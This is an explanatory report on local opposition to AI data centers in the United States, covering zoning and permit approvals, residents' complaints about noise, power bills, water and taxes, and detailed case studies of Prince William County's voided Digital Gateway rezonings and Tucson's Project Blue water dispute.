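# Local opposition to AI data centers in the United States and its possible leverage over frontier AI

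## What AI data centers are and who can stop one

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, with the power and cooling they need. Websites, email, video streaming and card payments have relied on data centers for decades, mostly without drawing much public attention. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies began to build far larger sites to train and run AI models, and residents in nearly every American state organized against them. Most of their objections concern land, noise, electricity bills, water, air pollution and tax breaks rather than AI itself. But these sites also supply the computing capacity, or compute, behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A county board's vote on whether farmland can be used for a data center may therefore have a small effect, intended or not, on how fast those models develop.

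### What a data center contains

A data center looks like a warehouse from the outside. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of them in the world. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), describes a building that holds servers, storage drives and network equipment. Chillers or cooling towers stand on the roof or beside the building. The site also has trailer-sized diesel backup generators (a median of 35 per site) and a substation that connects it to high-voltage lines. A small data center needs 5 to 20 megawatts of power and a large one needs 100 or more, compared with about 10 for a Virginia town of 10,000 people.

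JLARC sorts data centers by who uses them. An enterprise data center belongs to a single company, typically a bank or an insurer, and serves only that company. The owner of a colocation data center rents space, power and cooling to tenants, often 20 or more, who bring their own machines. A hyperscale data center is a very large one that serves a company such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, which may own or lease the building. Measures aimed at the biggest sites use different thresholds, 50 megawatts in New York and 20 megawatts in a bill before Congress, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

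AI data centers differ from ordinary cloud computing in how much power they use in a small space. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains the engineering. A standard rack of 72 AI chips, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. To release the heat outdoors, the site can evaporate water in a cooling tower, which uses the water up, or blow air over refrigerator coils, which saves most of the water but needs more fans. Choosing the coils to address complaints about water may therefore lead to more complaints about noise.

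Sites for training AI models and sites for running them are fairly similar. Training, which means processing vast amounts of data to produce a model, can happen anywhere with land and power because no user is waiting for an answer. Running a model for users (inference) can be located almost as freely, because the network delay is short compared with the time the model takes to respond. A signal from Texas takes about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, on Epoch AI's figures, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Financial transactions, by contrast, need a data center close by. Epoch AI counts experiments, training and inference as uses of the same sites. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A town that rejects a data center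 will often not know whether it would have been used for experiments, training or inference.

As of November 2026, the largest AI data center by power was in New Carlisle, Indiana, run by Amazon for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment alone draws 1,037 megawatts, just over a gigawatt. One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost of a gigawatt of servers, buildings included, at $44 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

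### The chain of approvals

A data center project needs several private deals and public decisions, which can overlap, and no single office approves all of them. The rules vary by state. Virginia's are among the best documented, partly because of *Getting It Right* (2026), a guide for residents by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group.

The developer first secures the land, often through a subsidiary or shell company. Local officials who know which company will use the site have often signed a confidentiality agreement. Only the buyer and seller decide on the deal, so other residents have no formal say. Residents can search property and company records to find out who is behind the purchase and what else that company has built, and those who own land the developer wants can decline to sell.

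Residents have the most power through zoning. A zoning ordinance divides a town or county into districts and lists the uses that each district allows. Where the list includes data centers "by right", planning staff check the plans against standards such as height and distance from the property line, and the locality must let the project go ahead if the plans comply. This process involves no hearing or vote, and elected officials may not hear of the project beforehand. Elsewhere the ordinance may require a special permit. Then the elected board (or sometimes an appointed one) must give notice, hold hearings and vote, and it can attach conditions on water or noise without the developer's consent. If the district does not allow data centers at all, the developer needs the local government to rezone the land, which means changing the uses allowed there. Rezoning also requires hearings and a vote,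 although in Virginia the locality can impose only conditions that the developer volunteers.

Residents can attend these hearings in large numbers, speak at them, petition the board and vote its members out. They can also press for changes to the ordinance. In Peculiar, Missouri, officials removed data centers from the zoning code in 2024 after a residents' campaign, ending a $1.5 billion proposal. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes the case. It is the first report from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security firm 10a Labs. By-right zoning can give developers a way around such opposition. According to the same report, the developer DC Blox withdrew a proposal in Henrico County, Virginia, in November 2024 after objections about noise and appearance. Three months later, it proposed a building a third of the size on a part of the site that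 needed no rezoning.

Environmental permits usually come later. State agencies license large water withdrawals and generator emissions, and federal agencies get involved if, for example, a project would damage protected wetlands. Residents can comment on an application or challenge a permit. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity has contested well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for OpenAI and Oracle, arguing that the state skipped required public notice (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). The Southern Environmental Law Center considers these permits a weaker place to intervene than zoning. Developers can often design a project to need fewer of them, the agencies are further from the people affected, and the project already has local approval by then. Many sites also buy their water from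 the local utility, so the utility makes the withdrawal.

The site also needs a connection to the grid, which may require the utility to build new lines and substations. A state commission may have to approve them, giving residents another hearing. In the Bren Mar district of Fairfax County, Virginia, neighbors of a project called Plaza 500 shifted their focus to the power supply after county supervisors gave the data center initial approval. Dominion Energy, the local utility, wanted to build a five-acre substation and 120-foot transmission lines, and the state regulator scheduled a public hearing on them for January 2025, FFXnow reported.

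Tax agreements are last on the list, though they can be made much earlier in the process. State legislatures decide whether data centers pay sales tax on their equipment, while counties and cities set local property taxes and negotiate reductions. Residents can lobby both, and newly elected local officials can reopen a deal. In December 2023, Amazon won approval for a $6 billion project in King George County, Virginia, that included a tax abatement. Within months, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate the deal.

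### The five complaints

A data center campus can cover thousands of acres, often of farmland or woods. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, found that 29 percent of the state's operating data center properties lie within 200 feet of residential land. Some neighbors describe a constant low hum, audible indoors, which they blame for migraines and lost sleep. The noise behind these complaints ranged from 40 to 59 decibels, typically within local limits of 55 or 60, so noise ordinances rarely help. A single building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, and a large campus can take as long as seven years.

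*Electricity bills.* Utilities recover the cost of new power plants and lines from their customers. Residents fear that they will pay for equipment that only the data center needs. A 2024 study for Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) found that the state's data centers were paying the full cost of their service, but that rising demand could still add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's costs by 2040, before inflation.

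Data centers that cool by evaporation can use a lot of the local water supply. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites reports that one large company's hyperscale sites use about 200 million gallons each per year. Use varies widely, though, and most of the Virginia sites that JLARC examined used no more water than a large office building. Concern is strongest where water is already scarce, as in New Mexico or around the shrinking Great Salt Lake in Utah.

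*Air pollution.* Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles. They run mainly for testing, and JLARC estimated that they produce less than 4 percent of regional nitrogen oxide emissions in Northern Virginia. On-site gas plants are a more serious concern because they may run around the clock as the site's main power source. Harvard researchers estimated that one such plant, at a proposed campus in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, would emit about 327 tons of fine particles a year.

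Virginia's sales-tax exemption saved the data center industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Opponents ask what the public gets in return, since a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people once it opens, compared with about 1,500 at the height of construction. Part of the return is the property tax that data centers pay, which made up between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established data center markets.

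### Who the opponents are

Several early disputes in Northern Virginia were over data centers already in operation. Residents of Brook Haven in Loudoun County complained to the county about noise in 2021, and residents of Great Oak in Prince William County called the police about a data center in May 2022. By November 2022, residents of Bren Mar had persuaded Fairfax planners to shelve the first version of Plaza 500. In 2023 local groups joined the Sierra Club and other conservation organizations in a statewide Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition. Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025) describes how the coalition began. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials over a data center in June 2023, and in November 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed the town council members who had backed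 an Amazon data center.

Data Center Watch's first count, up to March 2025, found 142 opposition groups in 24 states, 42 of them in Virginia. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 833 groups in 49 states a year later. Some of that growth may reflect a wider search, since the first count covered only 28 states. But Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that the number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, which is hard to explain by a change in method. The tracker also defines opposition broadly. Its first count included groups that wanted stricter rules or were fighting a power line, as well as groups trying to stop a data center.

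The dispute spread to state governments in 2026, and legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to permits or construction), but the governor vetoed it. By late July, New York's governor had ordered one. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). By September, with the November midterm elections approaching, NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) described the issue as a source of division within both parties.

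Most opposition groups start when a few neighbors hear of a project, open a Facebook page and turn up at meetings. They have little money, but they elect the board. Established organizations such as the Sierra Club bring staff, lobbyists and lawyers. In rural areas, Levy found, conservative ranchers and farmers have joined left-leaning environmentalists over water and farmland. Building-trades unions, whose members get the construction work, often send people to the same meetings to speak in favor of the project.

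Opposition to data centers is bipartisan. Among politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025, Data Center Watch counted 55 percent Republicans and 45 percent Democrats, although large projects also tend to go to Republican states. Republicans more often object to tax incentives and strain on the grid, and Democrats to environmental damage. Fortune (2026) reported that a Republican-led bill in South Carolina, where Republicans control the state government, sought to restrict such subsidies. Opponents also disagree about remedies. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who co-founded HumansFirst, the group that coordinated the July protests, does not support moratoriums like New York's. Grist describes the opposition as a series of separate fights, and some of the organizers and scholars it interviewed expect the issue to become partisan in time, as fracking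 did.

### From buildings to AI models

All five complaints are material grievances, meaning they concern concrete burdens that a developer can in principle address without changing its AI. It can install quieter fans, reuse its cooling water, pay for its own power lines or give up a tax break. It can also build the project, or an equivalent one, elsewhere, which may satisfy the town that objected but leave the national supply of compute much the same. A board that refuses a rezoning has authority only over that land, not over what the company trains in the next county.

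Distrust of AI companies may be one link between local opposition to data centers and wider concerns about AI. Brookings argues that people see data centers as the physical form of the leading AI companies, and that some opponents also worry about lost jobs and those companies' power. Grist found that existential fears about AI, light pollution and greenhouse gases are among the concerns that bring people into local fights. Neither source shows that such fears about AI decide many votes on data center sites.

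The other is leverage, the power to withhold something AI developers need until the developers or lawmakers accept conditions. Frontier AI needs very large sites, and local governments can refuse them. These refusals would give opponents leverage over AI only if they reduced the total supply of compute faster than companies could relocate, and if the opponents demanded something that concerns AI models. Most now ask for quiet, water and lower bills. The question is whether a movement that began with those demands could slow frontier AI development or win binding rules on it.

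## The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia: a dispute over land

The Digital Gateway was a plan to build up to 37 data centers on farmland in Gainesville, in western Prince William County, Northern Virginia. It would have been the largest data center complex in the world. The county board approved it in December 2023 after a 27-hour meeting. Neighbors won a lawsuit over how the county had advertised that meeting, and the last developer abandoned the project in July 2026.

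### The land and the plan

The Digital Gateway began in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when landowners and homeowners approached members of the county board about selling to data center developers. This history comes from All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026), which draws on a longer feature in Northern Virginia Magazine. The developers Compass Datacenters and QTS took up the plan.

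*Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (Raphael 2026), the appeals court opinion that later decided the case, describes the proposals. Compass would have built 11.5 million square feet on 884 acres. QTS would have built 10.7 million square feet on two tracts of 534 and 342 acres to the north and south. The maximum height for most buildings would have been between 60 and 85 feet. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that opposed the project, estimated that the data centers would need 3 to 6 gigawatts of power, at least three times the estimate for Amazon's computing equipment in New Carlisle.

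The American Battlefield Trust's *Stop the Prince William Digital Gateway and Protect Manassas Battlefield* places the land in a narrow corridor between a state forest and Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles. The trust's president, David Duncan, said part of the site was on land the National Park Service defines as core battlefield. The battlefield connection brought in national preservation groups, which had lawyers and members far beyond Gainesville. The site was also outside the district the county had already set aside for data centers.

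### The case for building it

Ann Wheeler, the Democrat who chaired the county board, wanted the county to depend less on residential property taxes. She told the magazine that county budgets projected about $65 million in data center taxes for fiscal 2020 and about $550 million for fiscal 2027. WTVR's *Backlash to data centers prompts political upset in northern Virginia* reported that data centers in neighboring Loudoun County supplied 30 percent of general fund revenue by 2023 and had helped the county cut its residential tax rate. QTS promised tens of billions of dollars in investment and thousands of jobs. Wheeler also said the buildings would use air cooling and so need little water.

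The county's revenue figures support Wheeler's general argument, though revenue rose to $550 million without any buildings from the Digital Gateway. It is harder to judge how much the project itself would have added. Virginia Business' *Digital Gateway opponents score legal win* (2025) reported that the developers projected $500 million in local taxes over two decades, an average of $25 million a year, which looks low for a project of this size. Deshundra Jefferson, who challenged Wheeler in the 2023 Democratic primary, argued that the county was offering data centers discounted tax rates and getting too little in return.

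### The vote of December 2023

In November 2022 the board amended its comprehensive plan, the document that guides future land use, to favor data centers in the area. The land kept its agricultural zoning, so the developers then had to apply for three rezonings, which the board ruled on in a separate decision.

Before the board voted on the three rezonings, Wheeler lost the primary to Jefferson. The Republican nominee, Supervisor Jeanine Lawson, also opposed the project, so the next chair would oppose it whoever won in November. Wheeler's term ran to the end of the year. On November 8 the county's planning commission advised the board to reject all three rezonings, and the board scheduled its hearing for December 12.

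At the start of the hearing, Supervisor Robert Weir proposed postponing it until the county had given proper notice, but the board voted this down five to three. County staff then recommended denial, partly because the developers had not submitted the footprints of the buildings. More than 17 hours of public comment followed. In the early hours of December 13, while residents were still speaking, the developers submitted revised versions of the conditions they had volunteered to meet. Staff said they could not thoroughly vet the revisions in time. A motion to reject the rezonings failed on a four-four tie. A motion to approve them passed four to three, with one abstention, and Raphael's opinion calls Wheeler's vote the deciding one. Supervisor Yesli Vega suggested at the meeting that the board was rushing so that Wheeler could take part.

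### How a missed newspaper notice voided the approval

Virginia law at the time required two newspaper notices of a rezoning hearing, at least six days apart. Each had to include the full text of the proposed ordinance or name a place where residents could read it. County rules also required the hearing to be at least five days after the second notice.

The county planned to run its notices in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5, which would have met all of these requirements. The board's clerk emailed the order on November 20. The newspaper quoted $7,509.48 and asked for confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day. The clerk did not confirm, and the first notice did not run. The county kept the hearing date and ran notices on December 2, 5 and 9. The first two were three days apart and referred readers to documents at the clerk's office, which did not receive them until December 7.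 A resident, Kara Klaas, went to read the documents on December 4 and was told they were not yet available. The third notice appeared only three days before the hearing.

Two groups of residents sued within the 30-day legal deadline, and the trial judges disagreed. Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed the first suit in October 2024, reasoning that the newspaper had failed to publish a correct order, an error that state law excuses. The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners brought the second suit, which Judge Kimberly Irving heard in a five-day trial in June 2025. Irving found the clerk at fault and voided all three rezonings that August. On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld Irving's ruling and reversed Hudson's.

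The county and the developers had argued that the plaintiffs knew about the hearing anyway. Three of them had spoken at it. Raphael answered that public notice protects the whole community, and that a Virginia board gains the power to rezone land only by following the required steps. If it skips one, the ordinance is void from the start, regardless of the project's size or the turnout at the hearing. Raphael acknowledged that a locality could lose months of work by missing a deadline by one day, but the legislature had chosen exact rules for rezoning, while it requires only substantial compliance for some other decisions, such as abandoning a secondary road.

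The plaintiffs also needed standing, which meant showing that they lived close by and that the project threatened them in particular. Cameron Rohrer lived 130 feet from the Compass land and feared for the family's well. Jeffrey Jensen kept 25 beehives, and Jose Medina had two polo horses that were sensitive to noise. The court held that each rezoning needed its own nearby plaintiff. The southern tract had only one, Stephanie Chartrand, who lived 986 feet away, and its rezoning might have survived if Chartrand had not been a plaintiff.

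In an earlier suit, most of the same plaintiffs challenged the 2022 plan amendment, arguing that the supervisors had a legal duty to listen to and consider public comments. The Court of Appeals found no such duty. The residents could therefore enforce the rules for announcing a hearing, but could not require the board to consider what they said there.

### Why the county did not vote again

A void rezoning does not necessarily end a project, because the board can advertise a new hearing correctly and vote again. But the membership of Prince William's board had changed. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer for the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which supported the plaintiffs in court, said that voters had removed supervisors who backed the project and that the new board would not have approved it. In Merritt's view, public opposition finally ended the Digital Gateway.

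That is probably right, but the lawsuit was also necessary. The election came too late to prevent the vote, so if the notices had run on time, the new board would have inherited three valid rezonings. Without the election, a board that supported the project could have repeated the vote after the court ruling.

The board at first defended its predecessors' decision, at a cost the American Battlefield Trust puts at nearly $2 million. In April 2026, after the appeals ruling, residents and conservation groups pressed the county to drop the case, according to News From The States' *Va. Court of Appeals stops major data center development* (2026). The board and Compass both withdrew that month. QTS continued alone until July 2, when it dropped its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court and terminated the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed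 Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

The 2022 plan amendment remains in force, so another developer could still apply to rezone the land, but it would face an unsympathetic board. On July 7 the supervisors unanimously rejected a different data center plan covering nearly 2,000 acres, as reported in WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September they voted, again unanimously, to end automatic approvals for data centers, according to Lewis in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

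### How much data centers mattered at the polls

Data centers were a campaign issue in the 2023 primary and in at least two 2025 races for the Virginia House of Delegates. The vote counts below are from the Virginia Department of Elections' *2023 Chairman of the Board of Supervisors Democratic Primary* and the Virginia Public Access Project's candidate profiles, *Geary Higgins* and *Josh Thomas*.

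| Race | Winner | Runner-up | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| County chair, Democratic primary, 2023 | Jefferson, 13,496 | Wheeler, 12,231 | 4.9 |
| House District 21, 2023 | Thomas (D), 13,926 | Stirrup (R), 12,951 | 3.6 |
| House District 21, 2025 | Thomas (D), 18,386 | Gorham (R), 13,017 | 17.1 |
| House District 30, 2025 | McAuliff (D), 22,393 | Higgins (R), 21,544 | 1.9 |

The primary is the best evidence that data centers led to a politician's defeat. Both candidates were Democrats, so a swing between the parties cannot explain the result. Jefferson was also a newcomer running against an incumbent. A Prince William Times analysis, reported in *Gainesville, Brentsville absentee voters fueled Jefferson’s upset win* (Kiser, 2023), found that Jefferson's big leads came from the western areas most affected by data centers, while Wheeler won more narrowly in the east.

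Even so, other grievances may have contributed. Some residents accused Wheeler and the board of not following proper procedure, and Jefferson said that many voters saw data centers as a sign that the county listened to companies more than to citizens. Fewer than 26,000 people voted in the primary, although the county is the second most populous jurisdiction in the state. A few thousand angry residents can decide an election that small, but they might matter much less in a general election.

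In District 30, which covers parts of Loudoun and Fauquier counties, John McAuliff beat the Republican incumbent, Geary Higgins, by 849 votes. Data centers were enough of a problem for Higgins that his campaign used its website, *Re-Elect Delegate Geary Higgins*, to deny that he had ever pushed or profited from them. WTOP News' *Virginia Democrats expand majority in House of Delegates* (2025) noted that the district leaned Republican and that Donald Trump had narrowly won it in 2024. The margin was so small that data centers could easily have decided the race, but so could money, since McAuliff spent $3.2 million to Higgins's $1.3 million. Democrats also did very well statewide, winning the governorship and at least 64 of the 100 House seats. News From The States' *Blue wave rebuilds the House* reported that they flipped the 75th District, in suburban Chesterfield County near Richmond, by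 about five points.

Josh Thomas's much larger win in District 21, mostly in Prince William, is weaker evidence of how voters felt about data centers. News From The States' *Data centers dominate House District 21 race between Thomas and Gorham* (2025) found that both candidates had made data center reform a key part of their campaigns, so voters who cared about it could have chosen either. Gregory Gorham spent about $22,000, while Thomas's Republican opponent two years earlier spent $2.4 million. In WTOP News' *Democrats celebrate gains in Prince William, Loudoun after House of Delegates wins* (2025), Thomas credited voters' trust in Democrats and their anger over the federal government shutdown. The issue had a clearer effect on the candidates, since neither party's nominee campaigned in defense of the industry's existing rules.

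### A method for other counties

The Prince William campaign combined several tactics that residents elsewhere can use. Opponents filled the hearings and found allies with money and lawyers. They checked the county's paperwork as closely as the project, and a lawyer for one group warned the board in writing about the notices the day before the hearing. They then sued within 30 days, with plaintiffs who lived near each tract and could describe specific harms. Meanwhile, they helped elect a board that would not approve the project a second time.

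*Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), by Williams Mullen, a law firm that represents developers, warned that procedural errors can overturn even large, prominent approvals, and that challengers will often be able to show standing. In November 2026 a judge halted construction of a Google data center in Botetourt County, in southwestern Virginia, and ordered a public hearing. *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing* (Dickens, 2026) reports that a resident had sued, arguing that local officials and Google's property developer had broken open-meetings and open-records law. The tactic is similar to the one used against the Digital Gateway, though the resident may have arrived at it independently.

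A legal challenge like this works only where officials make a mistake, and they can learn from one. Prince William rewrote its notice rules in November 2024 to match the state's. Opponents also have no rezoning to challenge when a project is allowed by right. The county's decision to end automatic approvals therefore matters more than it may appear to, because residents can contest every project that now needs a hearing and can sue if the county errs.

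The court considered harms involving noise, traffic, power lines, views, water and property values, none of them specific to AI. Northern Virginia still has more than 150 hyperscale data centers. But John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, told Northern Virginia Magazine that limited power and local opposition are changing where companies build new ones, with investment moving inland toward Texas and the Midwest.

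## Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona: a dispute over water

Project Blue is a data center campus under construction on 290 acres of desert southeast of Tucson, Arizona. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, first planned to cool it with city water, which the city would supply only if it annexed the site. In August 2025 the Tucson City Council unanimously rejected the annexation. Beale then redesigned the cooling and went ahead under county authority.

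### The land sale and the unnamed customer

Pima County owned the land and had set it aside for industry. On June 17, 2025, its Board of Supervisors voted three to two to sell the site to Beale for $20.8 million, and rezoned it to allow data centers. Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) put the total investment at $3.6 billion, two-thirds of it for equipment. The county expected 3,000 construction jobs and about 180 permanent ones. It did not say which company would operate the data centers.

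In 2023, Pima County signed an agreement not to name Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, for five years or until the project was complete, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025). The county also agreed to give the company ten days' notice of any public records request for the information, so that the company could go to court. In the summer of 2025, the county administrator released a memo naming Amazon. County officials told the Arizona Daily Star that this was a mistake. Amazon said it had no commitment to the project.

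City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, a public information page, defends nondisclosure agreements on the grounds that companies do not want to alert competitors or unsettle employees, and that governments that refuse to sign may lose the investment. But the city manager acknowledged there that secrecy had left a "communication void". The supervisors had already sold the land by the time residents learned who might use it. In September 2025 the county began requiring disclosure of a company's name before any vote on its project.

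### The original water plan

Tucson's officials planned to annex the site and supply it with water. Beale would use drinking water for cooling at first, then switch to reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater. It would pay more than $100 million for an 18-mile pipeline and related works. The city expected Beale to need drinking water for less than two years, but the developer's lawyer confirmed to the Arizona Daily Star that it could be two or three.

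The first phase would have used an average of 440 acre-feet of water a year, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue Virtual Town Hall* (2025). An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. Beale was also considering a second site. At full size, the two sites together would have used 1,910 acre-feet a year, or 6 percent of the city's reclaimed water supply.

Beale promised to offset all of this water use by saving or supplying at least as much elsewhere. It could do the work itself or pay the city about $750 per acre-foot, which comes to $330,000 a year for the first phase. The money could go to leak repairs, efficient plumbing or the cleanup of contaminated wells. City manager Tim Thomure, a former head of Tucson Water, said the project's net water use would be zero, News From The States reported.

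Critics doubted that the city could enforce the promise. Even with enforcement, a leak repair offsets new demand only if the city would not have fixed the leak anyway, and buying credits for water already stored underground adds no new water.

### The council's refusal

Opponents organized as the No Desert Data Center Coalition and packed a series of public meetings. The city had scheduled its final decisions for October and November 2025, but the council ended negotiations on August 6. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) shows that members had concerns beyond water. Several criticized the secrecy, and Paul Cunningham said the city could not guarantee that residents would not pay for some of the power supply.

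Nikki Lee, who represented the adjoining part of the city, voted with the rest of the council but had warned the day before that Beale had other sites in the region. Ending the project in Tucson "removes us from the process entirely", Lee said in a statement quoted in New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*.

### How the project continued under the county

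Beale did not need another site because the Pima County rezoning still stood, whereas the court had voided the rezonings in Prince William County. The city controlled only the water, so Beale could get around the refusal by using much less. Beale Infrastructure (2025) announced on September 17 that it would cool the site with air and use no water for industrial cooling, which made the pipeline unnecessary. Forecast tax revenue over ten years fell from $250 million to $152 million, almost entirely because Tucson lost its $97 million share.

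The land sale had been contingent on annexation, so opponents argued the county could now refuse to complete it. Beale replied that the condition existed to protect the buyer and that the company had waived it. Supervisor Matt Heinz thought blocking the sale would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

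On December 16 the supervisors voted three to two for a further agreement with Beale. AZ Luminaria's *Pima County supervisors approve agreement outlining Beale's commitments on Project Blue* (2025) lists the terms. Beale committed to air cooling, $15 million in community donations, and "commercially reasonable efforts" to match all its electricity use with renewable energy, with annual outside verification. Supervisor Andrés Cano, who voted no, called the agreement a "press release with an exit door". But the board's chair, Scott (2025), called it enforceable in *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project* and said it covered some commitments that the county had expected the city to secure.

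The Arizona Corporation Commission, the state utility regulator, had approved the power supply two weeks earlier by four votes to one. The ten-year agreement lets the site draw up to 286 megawatts from Tucson Electric Power. Its *ACC Approves TEP Energy Supply Agreement, Ensures Customer Protections* (2025) says that the utility must serve every customer in its territory and that the type of project did not affect the vote. Commissioner Rachel Walden dissented because she thought the contract did too little to protect other customers.

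Opponents still have some chances to intervene. The power agreement covers only the first of three phases, and each later phase needs a new one. Attorney General Kris Mayes also went to court to challenge a provision that lets the utility and Beale set rate schedules between themselves (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*).

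### Why less water usually means more electricity

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. The liquid loop that cools AI chips needs little new water because the same liquid keeps circulating. Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) notes that more of the water use comes from removing heat from the building. A developer's promise of a "closed loop" does not establish how much water a site will use, because the loop may still pass its heat to an evaporative cooling tower.

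Evaporative cooling uses little electricity because it needs power only for pumps and fans. Each liter of water that evaporates removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. The method works best in dry air, which makes it most attractive in deserts, where water is scarce.

An air-cooled system has to release heat into air that may already be hotter than the building. A compressor squeezes a refrigerant until it is hotter than the outside air, and fans then blow the heat away. The compressor works hardest on hot afternoons, when homes are also running their air conditioning. On cool days, an operator can often use outside air with little or no help from compressors or evaporation. The original design for Project Blue probably relied on outside air for much of the year, because evaporating 440 acre-feet of water a year would remove only about 15 percent of the heat from a 286-megawatt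 site running constantly.

Beale kept the same 286-megawatt limit after the redesign. If the site reaches that limit, any extra power used for cooling will leave less for computing. In December 2025 three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon had left the project because air cooling did not suit its operations, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta. Beale told regulators the next day that it expected to have a customer by the time the site opened, according to AZ Luminaria's *Arizona Corporation Commission gives green light to Project Blue power agreement* (2025). If the sources were right, the dispute changed who would use the site without reducing its power supply.

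### The site in 2026

The air-cooled site still needs water for bathrooms, kitchens, fire suppression and the initial fill of its cooling loop. In January 2026 the state approved two wells on the property, with permits for up to 96.5 acre-feet a year. Beale told the Arizona Daily Star that it expected to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, about as much as two or three restaurants. Filling the loop would take another one to three million gallons, and manufacturers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years.

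Water also caused trouble during construction. In late April a contractor used a Tucson Water meter to fill trucks and spray the site to control dust. Thomure demanded that Beale repay the city with two acre-feet of water credits, and the city revoked the meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, which the contractor blamed on the loss of the meter. Cree (2026) reports in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that a recycling business stopped selling water to the construction crews in July after a public backlash.

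None of this stopped the work. By late 2026 crews had cleared the land and drilled the wells, and Beale said the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026). The county had originally expected the first building to open in 2027. The redesign and the search for a customer may explain some of the delay. Similar disputes had begun in nearby Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County. *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules* (Cree, 2026) reports that Pima County was considering zoning rules on cooling, noise and distance from neighbors, with a decision due in December.

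### Was the water complaint justified?

The city equated the first phase's 440 acre-feet of water a year with the use of 1,760 houses, or about 223 gallons a day per house. At that rate, the air-cooled design's 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day would equal the use of 67 to 90 houses.

| Plan | Acre-feet a year | Gallons a day | Equivalent houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, first phase | 440 | 393,000 | 1,760 |
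| Original design, two sites at full size | 1,910 | 1.7 million | 7,640 |
| Air-cooled design, Beale's estimate | 17 to 22 | 15,000 to 20,000 | 67 to 90 |
| Maximum under the well permits | 96.5 | 86,000 | 386 |

Those who think the complaint is overstated can point out that even the original first phase would have used about as much water as one Tucson golf course. Farms use far more. An acre of alfalfa in southern Arizona needs roughly six acre-feet a year, so 440 acre-feet would irrigate only about 75 acres. Arizona faces deep cuts to its Colorado River supply, but researchers interviewed for Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) said data centers were not to blame.

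These comparisons leave out the water that power plants use. Solar panels and wind turbines need very little, but a gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If such plants supplied all 286 megawatts around the clock, they would use about 1,500 acre-feet a year, more than three times the first phase's planned use on site. The real figure should be lower because the utility's supply includes solar power. Air cooling would still save water overall. Even if it raised the site's electricity use by a tenth and gas plants supplied all of the increase, they would evaporate about 150 more acre-feet a year, while the site would save more than 400.

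The main reply is that water shortages are local. A national total combines data centers in wet regions with those in deserts, and a small share of national water use can still strain one river or aquifer. Company averages have the same weakness. Amazon's *2025 AWS Summary* reports a worldwide average of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, while the original plan for Project Blue works out to about 0.22 at full power. Even if a data center would use less water than a distant farm, that does not make the farm's water available to Tucson. Where supplies are already shrinking, someone has to save or import water for each large new user.

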